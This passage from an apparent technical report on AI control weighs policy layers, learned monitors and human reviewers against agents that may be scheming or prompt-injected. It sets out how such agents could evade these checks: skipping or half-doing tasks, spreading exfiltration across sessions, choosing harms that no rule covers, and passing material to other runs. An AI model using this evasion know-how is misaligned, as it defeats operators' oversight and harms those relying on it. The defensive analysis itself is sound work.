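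In practice, a monitor can enforce a stricter rule for such an agent. Under Tether's fuller policy, once the agent has read the inventory, it can't send anything to an outside site, so its choice of message can't reveal anything there. Denials, timing and the absence of an expected message could still carry information. The disk-check program suggested earlier leaves less to leak because it answers one fixed question without showing the agent the inventory.

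### Work left undone or done badly

A policy layer acts only when the agent proposes an action. If the maintenance agent notices that a disk is failing and doesn't report it, the layer has nothing to deny. Similarly, if a scheming agent wants to prevent a backup, it can just not run it, and blocking its other actions won't make the backup happen.

Poor effort is just as hard to stop. The agent might check one of the server's twelve disks and report that the check is complete. The layer allows every call because each is within the agent's permissions. An agent could also work carefully on tasks it favors and carelessly on others, without breaking any rule.

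Plan checking catches some omissions before the work begins. CaMeLoT, the plan checker from Nikolaou and colleagues, can reject a plan if any path through it leaves out a required step. The maintenance agent's operators could do something similar for jobs with a known sequence of steps, such as the monthly disk check, even if the agent improvises the rest of its work.

A policy layer can detect that an agent has failed to act only if the rule sets a deadline, and only after the deadline has passed. If the agent must report a failing disk within 24 hours, the layer can detect a missing report, but a rule that only requires a report eventually can never be visibly broken. The layer can't make the agent write the report, but it can alert the owner, suspend the agent's other permissions or start a fixed script that sends the disk's readings. The 24 hours have to run from when the disk's own sensor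 shows the fault, because if they ran from when the agent recorded it, an agent that recorded nothing would never miss a deadline.

Both methods establish that a step is planned or has happened. To judge how well the agent did it, the operators need a test of the result, such as one that compares the disks listed in the report with those installed in the server:

| What the agent does | Plan check | Deadline for the report | Test of the report |
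|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the disk check out of the plan | Catches it | Catches it if no report arrives | Has nothing to test |
| Plans the check but never finishes | Misses it | Catches it | Has nothing to test |
| Checks one disk and reports only that one | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Checks all twelve but ignores an unusual warning sign | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The policy layer should test the report against readings that the agent can't alter. Otherwise, the agent could just list all twelve disks. But if fixed code can read every disk and recognize a fault, the company hardly needs an agent for that part of the job. It needs one to look for signs of a fault that no rule anticipates, and the layer can't judge the agent's effort on that work. The company can keep such work away from an untrusted agent when a missed fault would be serious, or have someone else repeat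 a sample of it.

### Harm spread over sessions and agents

Harm can also come from a combination of permitted steps spread across several records. For example, the maintenance agent might copy the inventory into its status report on Monday and upload the report on Wednesday. A rule catches this only if it can use information saved from the earlier session.

Some monitors check only a fixed period of past activity. Dogwood, from Amazon Web Services, applies rules to a log of past tool calls. According to Sistla and colleagues, its rules look back at most 24 hours by default. If an agent copied the inventory on Monday, a rule against uploading the copy would therefore no longer block the upload on Wednesday.

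A longer log doesn't fully solve the problem, because a Dogwood rule has to spell out each sequence of copies that it covers. With *m* kinds of copying action, covering every chain of up to *k* copies takes this many patterns:

*m + m² + … + mᵏ*

With three kinds of action, chains of up to four copies produce 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns. A broader rule could block any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block reports that contain no inventory data.

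Labels avoid this growth because each copy inherits its label from the one before, so one rule covers a chain of any length. But the labels have to survive between sessions. In Tether's formal model, every run begins with the labels the owner assigned. If Wednesday's session began that way, the report would be Public again and the layer would allow the upload. Operators would have to save the labels with the files, somewhere the agent can't change them. Over months of work, labels on files the agent keeps editing can rise but not fall, so operators would also need a reviewed way to lower them.

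Limits on quantity raise a similar issue. If ten agents may each upload ten files a day, together they may upload a hundred. Agents could also get around a limit on how many disk-check results each can send out, by each obtaining a few answers and combining them. A shared counter solves this, but every agent's layer has to consult it before allowing an action. Tether doesn't yet support counters. Sistla and colleagues leave multi-agent systems to future work, as does Chinaei.

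Securing each agent separately does not always secure the whole system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent directs one agent that reads a database and another that sends messages. CaMeL protected all three, but an instruction planted in the database still caused the system to send job applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator treated the instruction as untrusted data, but the coordinator then included it in a request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted.

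Peters-Gill and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond this example. They study hierarchies in which agents call other agents as tools, and they require that only trusted information determine which tools the system calls. Under a mild assumption about what users can ask the agents to do, any such hierarchy with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data fails this requirement, even if each agent meets it individually.

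The proposed remedy sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so a value keeps its record of origin when it passes to another agent. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. Because the drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is so small, the main support for the new design is the counterexample and the theoretical result. The design also lowers task success, though only modestly for the strongest models.

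These results cover attacks by outsiders who plant text, and the agents ran without CaMeL's data policies. Separate channels would help much less against a scheming coordinator, because the coordinator writes the instructions that the other agents trust. Protection would depend on a policy layer that checks every agent's actions and tracks the data the agents exchange.

Agents may also exchange information outside the operators' systems. In the July 2026 incident, AISI found that an agent had left material on a public website, which agents in other runs found and used. AISI was assessing these agents independently, so a rule that tracked only one run would not have detected the connection. A shared record could show that one run posted to the site and another later read from it. The operators could then treat anything read from that site as possibly coming from another agent, although they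 couldn't see who else had changed the site between the post and the read. A rule that allowed downloads but no posts would have been simpler, because it would have stopped the first agent from leaving the material there.

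## Working with learned monitors and human reviewers, and what it costs

Fixed rules can't judge the content of a permitted edit to the billing program, but a learned monitor can read the edit and may notice that every invoice now rounds up. Operators can therefore divide the work. The policy layer limits what the agent can do at all, and the learned monitor judges the meaning of what the layer lets through. People decide the few cases that neither can settle. For the maintenance agent, this could work as follows:

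| Proposed action | Policy layer | Learned monitor | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the inventory | Denies it | Has no say | Not involved |
| Upload a public status report | Allows it | Finds nothing wrong | Not involved |
| Fix a spelling mistake in the billing program | Holds it in a staged copy | Releases it | Not involved |
| Change how the billing program rounds | Holds it in a staged copy | Flags the change | Decides whether to release it |

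Aljumaily and colleagues tested the automated part of this arrangement by adding a learned detector, and marking of untrusted text, to their strictest fixed monitor. None of the 156 attacks on either model succeeded, not even the false status reports that the fixed monitor alone had let through. The larger model still completed every harmless task. The smaller one completed only 44%, down from 71% with the fixed monitor alone, so a poor detector can greatly reduce the amount of useful work an agent completes.

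### Why approval should not override a denial

Let *P* be the set of actions that the policy layer allows and *M* the set that the learned monitor allows. An operator can combine the two checks in either of these ways:

- Both must approve, so the agent can take the actions in *P ∩ M*.
- Either approval is enough, so the agent can take the actions in *P ∪ M*.

If both must approve, the agent can never do anything outside *P*, however badly the monitor judges, so anything proved about the policy still holds. If either approval is enough, the agent can do anything the monitor approves. The proof that secret data never enters the agent's memory, for example, relies on the policy denying every read of a secret file, so it would fail if the monitor could reverse one of those denials.

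Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose that a monitor wrongly approves a forbidden action with probability *q*, independently each time. The chance of at least one wrong approval in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a monitor misses each harmful action with probability *q* = 1%, and its errors are independent, an agent that makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. Real errors aren't independent, but an agent that works under the same monitor for months gets many attempts.

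The policy language that Sistla and colleagues built for Tether has a separate keyword for each way of combining policies. A policy can *require* another, so that both must allow the action. It can also *grant* what another policy allows, but a grant applies only to actions that no rule matches, so it can't reverse an explicit denial. An operator could grant what a learned monitor allows, so that the monitor covers tools nobody has written rules for yet. Those actions would be only as safe as the monitor, but explicit denials would still hold.

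Claude Code partly works this way. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's permission rules apply before Auto Mode's classifier sees a command. Auto Mode also ignores any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, because commands allowed by that rule would skip the classifier. The classifier should never approve commands in a category Anthropic calls "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside site. These denials aren't fixed rules in the sense used here, because the classifier first has to recognize that a command belongs to the category.

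Some fixed denials are mistakes. When Tether treats a search of the whole disk as reading the secret files, a learned monitor could flag the denial to the policy's owner as a likely mistake. The owner could then correct the rule for every later case, but the agent's work would have to wait until then. The monitor can safely overrule the layer by denying an action the rules allow, because that can only shrink the set of possible actions.

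### Guarantees that depend on a classifier

A learned monitor can also supply the facts that fixed rules use. Sistla and colleagues suggest covering semantic harm this way, with a trusted language model that labels what each action does. Tether's guarantees would then hold "modulo the classifier's correctness". For example, a classifier could label edits that change how the billing program calculates totals, and a rule could hold each labeled edit for review. People could prove that no labeled edit reaches customers without review, but that proof would still hold if the classifier missed one such edit in ten and the layer released the missed edits unreviewed.

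Palumbo and colleagues built both kinds of rule into OpenClaw, a personal assistant that they split into separate agents for a user's private life, manager, project team and client. When the manager's agent asked whether the user was free that week, the private agent drafted a reply that mentioned doctor's appointments and a family dinner. One rule uses a language model to check whether a reply gives reasons for being busy. It blocked this draft, and the second draft gave only times. If the model had missed a reason, the manager would have seen it. Another rule releases project data to the client only if a vice president has recorded an approval, so the wording of the reply doesn't affect the decision.

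The same limit applies to checks that use ordinary software. In a second deployment, Palumbo and colleagues stopped a coding agent from publishing code until security scanners had passed every recent edit, so the agent couldn't satisfy the rule by scanning first and editing afterwards. The rule guarantees that the scans took place, but any flaw they miss is published with the code.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how often such labels are right. A language model read the descriptions of 100 tools and labeled what each could do, such as spend money or delete something. Its full set of labels matched the human ones for 69% of the tools, and its main label was right for 90%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so accuracy might be higher on an ordinary collection. The system asks the user when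 the model is unsure, but it applies the wrong rule without warning when the model is confident and wrong.

### When harm is rare

If almost all the work is harmless, most of what even an accurate check blocks will be harmless. Sistla and colleagues warn that this base-rate problem will affect Tether, because real attacks are rare in ordinary use. An example shows the size of the effect, using the 4.7% false-positive rate from Tether's tests and invented figures for the rest.

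Suppose agents carry out 100,000 tasks, 10 of which are harmful, and the fixed rules cover 7 of those 10.

- Harmless tasks blocked: 0.047 × 99,990 ≈ 4,700
- Harmful tasks blocked: 7
- Share of blocks that are real catches: 7 ÷ 4,707 ≈ 0.15%

About one block in 670 stops a real harm. For half of the blocks to do so, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.007%, or one harmless task in 14,000. If a person spent two minutes reviewing each block, finding the 7 that stop real harms would take about 157 hours.

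Most blocks don't need a human reviewer, because the agent can read the reason for the denial and try something else. False alarms from fixed rules also tend to repeat. If one badly written rule causes several hundred false alarms, correcting the rule removes them all, though someone has to examine enough blocks to find the pattern.

The learned monitor checks the 3 harmful tasks that no rule covers. If its recall is 90%, it misses 0.3 of them on average. Without the policy layer, it would have to check all 10 and would miss 1 on average, so the layer seems to prevent most of the harm that the monitor alone would miss.

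That result assumes that the agent doesn't respond to the rules. A scheming agent that knew them could choose only harms that they don't cover:

| Situation | Harms blocked by rules | Harms left to the monitor | Harms missed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy layer | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Policy layer, agent doesn't adapt | 7 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Policy layer, agent adapts | 0 | 10 | 1 |

If the agent adapts, the layer does not change the number of missed harms, only which harms remain possible. The maintenance agent can no longer upload the inventory, but it can still put errors into the billing program. Those errors are easier to repair, because the company can refund overcharged customers but cannot take back a leaked inventory. The rules are therefore most valuable where they cover severe or irreversible harms.

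The learned monitor may also do worse on the harms that remain. If its recall on them is 70%, it misses 3 of the 10. The agent could have chosen those harms without the layer, so the layer hasn't given it a new option. But operators should measure the monitor's recall on the harms that no rule covers, because an average over all harms could hide a weakness there.

### Lost work and slower work

False-positive rates vary greatly with the policy and the kind of work. Palumbo and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older model. They ran 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked ones five times under each form of enforcement, and regularly reminded the agent of the user's request:

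| Enforcement | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Mean running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 5.93 s |
| List of tools chosen for the task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 6.40 s |
| FORGE, rules on each action's effect and target | 0.9% | 62.5% | 7.70 s |
| FORGE, stricter information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 10.18 s |

Under FORGE's own rules, far fewer attacks succeeded, but the agent completed a quarter fewer harmless tasks. The stricter policy, taken from FIDES, reduced the number of harmless tasks completed by more than half and gave almost the same protection. It bans consequential actions after the agent has read untrusted text, which rules out the many office tasks that consist of reading a message and acting on it.

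FORGE's rules instead check the particular action. For example, if the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the monitor identifies that file from the file listing and allows only its deletion. These rules take more effort to write than a general ban, but they preserve more than half of the work that the ban would have prevented.

FORGE's rules denied the agent at least once in 151 of 485 harmless runs (31%), and the agent completed only 36 of those 151. In the airline tests, agents completed 52 of the 68 trials that contained a denial. A likely reason is that an airline agent could often satisfy the rule by asking the customer a question or looking something up, while many AgentDojo tasks offered no permitted way to finish. An operator can't assume that a rate such as Tether's 4.7% will hold for a different job.

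The rule checks themselves are fast, with a median time of less than a millisecond in the airline tests. But the mean running time on AgentDojo rose by 30% under FORGE's rules and by 72% under the stricter policy, partly because the agent makes further attempts after a denial. The median rose by only about 6% under FORGE's rules, so a minority of slow runs account for much of the increase in the mean. The delay was small in the airline tests, where denials were rarer. The average airline trial took 70.7 seconds with FORGE and 67.1 without it, and its cost rose from 25.7 to 26.6 cents.

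Tether has a different drawback, because it has to trace every program the agent runs. Sistla and colleagues report that the tracing slowed their experiments, and they expect a faster tool to replace it.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

Many systems ask a person to approve each risky action, but people stop paying attention when they receive too many requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, but most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

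The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and Auto Mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They blocked 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. The testers might have been more careful on their own projects, and Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making Auto Mode the default. But the gap is large, and other evidence also suggests that people approve by habit.

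*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request lacked an explanation of what the command would do. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure. A system that turns repeated approvals into a permanent permission could therefore be relying on approvals that users gave out of fatigue, without deciding whether the action should be allowed.

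Reviewers do better when sessions are short and requests are in plain language. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. Another group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence. The group that set rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% for the group that judged every action.

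The rules did little because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which denies nothing in advance and leaves the decision until the agent acts. When asked, people approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

### When to ask, and how often

If people can review only a few actions well, the system has to choose those actions carefully. In a simulation with a fully compromised agent, Aljumaily and colleagues found that asking reviewers about uses of the most dangerous tools added nothing to their strictest fixed monitor, which had already blocked every severe attack. The remaining harm came from ordinary tools, such as the one for writing reports.

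Requests triggered by labels worked better. Once the session contained untrusted data, the system also requested approval for less dangerous actions, including file edits. The average harm score fell from 0.69 to 0.26 on the ten-point scale. Reviewers received 0.57 requests per harmless task, up from 0.31 when only the tool's severity triggered requests. All these results assume a reviewer who initially catches 90% of bad requests and gets worse as the workload grows. The study did not test the approval rules with real people.

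Labeling untrusted data also works better against prompt injection than against scheming, because a scheming agent may act badly without reading any outside data. For AI control, the trigger for review should depend on what the action affects. The maintenance agent's operators could label the billing program as affecting customers and ask for review of any edit to it, whatever the agent had read.

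The number of approval requests also needs a limit. In the simulation, human review without a fixed monitor failed in every run to prevent severe harm. With a reviewer who never tired, it still failed in 92.6% of runs, because a small chance of error adds up over many requests. Aljumaily and colleagues propose an approval budget, which caps the number of requests per task and denies any beyond it. Without a fixed monitor, a budget of one request reduced failures from 100% to 17.3%. Combined with the strictest monitor and label-triggered review, the same budget cut the harm score from 0.24 to 0.04 and lowered the completion of harmless tasks by about half a percentage point.

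Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action after its classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This helps an honest agent that is stuck. If the agent may be scheming, pausing the session would be safer, because the user may be approving actions by habit.

Reviewers also need to see what they are approving. A request to run a setup script, an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), looks routine but authorizes whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen that links the proposed action to the relevant earlier steps and their combined consequences. For the maintenance agent's second upload,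 such a screen could show that the report now contains the inventory, which the upload command doesn't reveal.

Asking people to approve larger decisions may also help. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must have been about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people think harder about a plan than about each command in a long series. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) also recommends checkpoints that let people undo an agent's actions, so they don't have to catch every problem in advance.

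### Writing and maintaining the rules

Somebody has to write the policy before any of this works, and that may take years. Practical policies for SELinux took roughly five years.

Tether's rules were the same for every task, but its developers had to set labels and permissions for each of the more than 400 main tasks in the two benchmarks. A company would have to do similar work whenever it gave its agents a new kind of job.

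Language models can do much of the drafting, but checking the drafts is harder than it looks. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the airline's written policy into rules five times. Each translation was revised until its verdicts matched a language-model judge's on every recorded decision. On three new tasks, agents succeeded in every trial under a human-written policy, but in only 89% on average under the translated policies and 67% under the worst of them.

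Nearly all the failures happened because the translated rules required an approved reason, or a fresh confirmation, for every cancellation. The airline requires a reason only when the customer relies on travel insurance. The error didn't show up in the recordings because they contained only three attempted cancellations, all of which broke the policy. A rule that denied every cancellation would have matched them. Test recordings therefore need to include actions the policy should allow as well as ones it should deny.

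Policy layers still need work after deployment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, warn that a large organization with hundreds of software interfaces will accumulate duplicated and inconsistent rules. People under pressure also write rules that are too broad. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking them. Many of these rules allowed any script in a language such as Python, which in effect permits almost anything.

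Gaps in the policy increase harm, and the other safeguards only partly make up for them. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, the strictest monitor's harm score rose from 0.69 to 1.62 out of 10 when each rule had a one-in-five chance of being absent. Label-triggered human review brought it down to 0.80. With no rules, the score was 10 with or without the reviewers.
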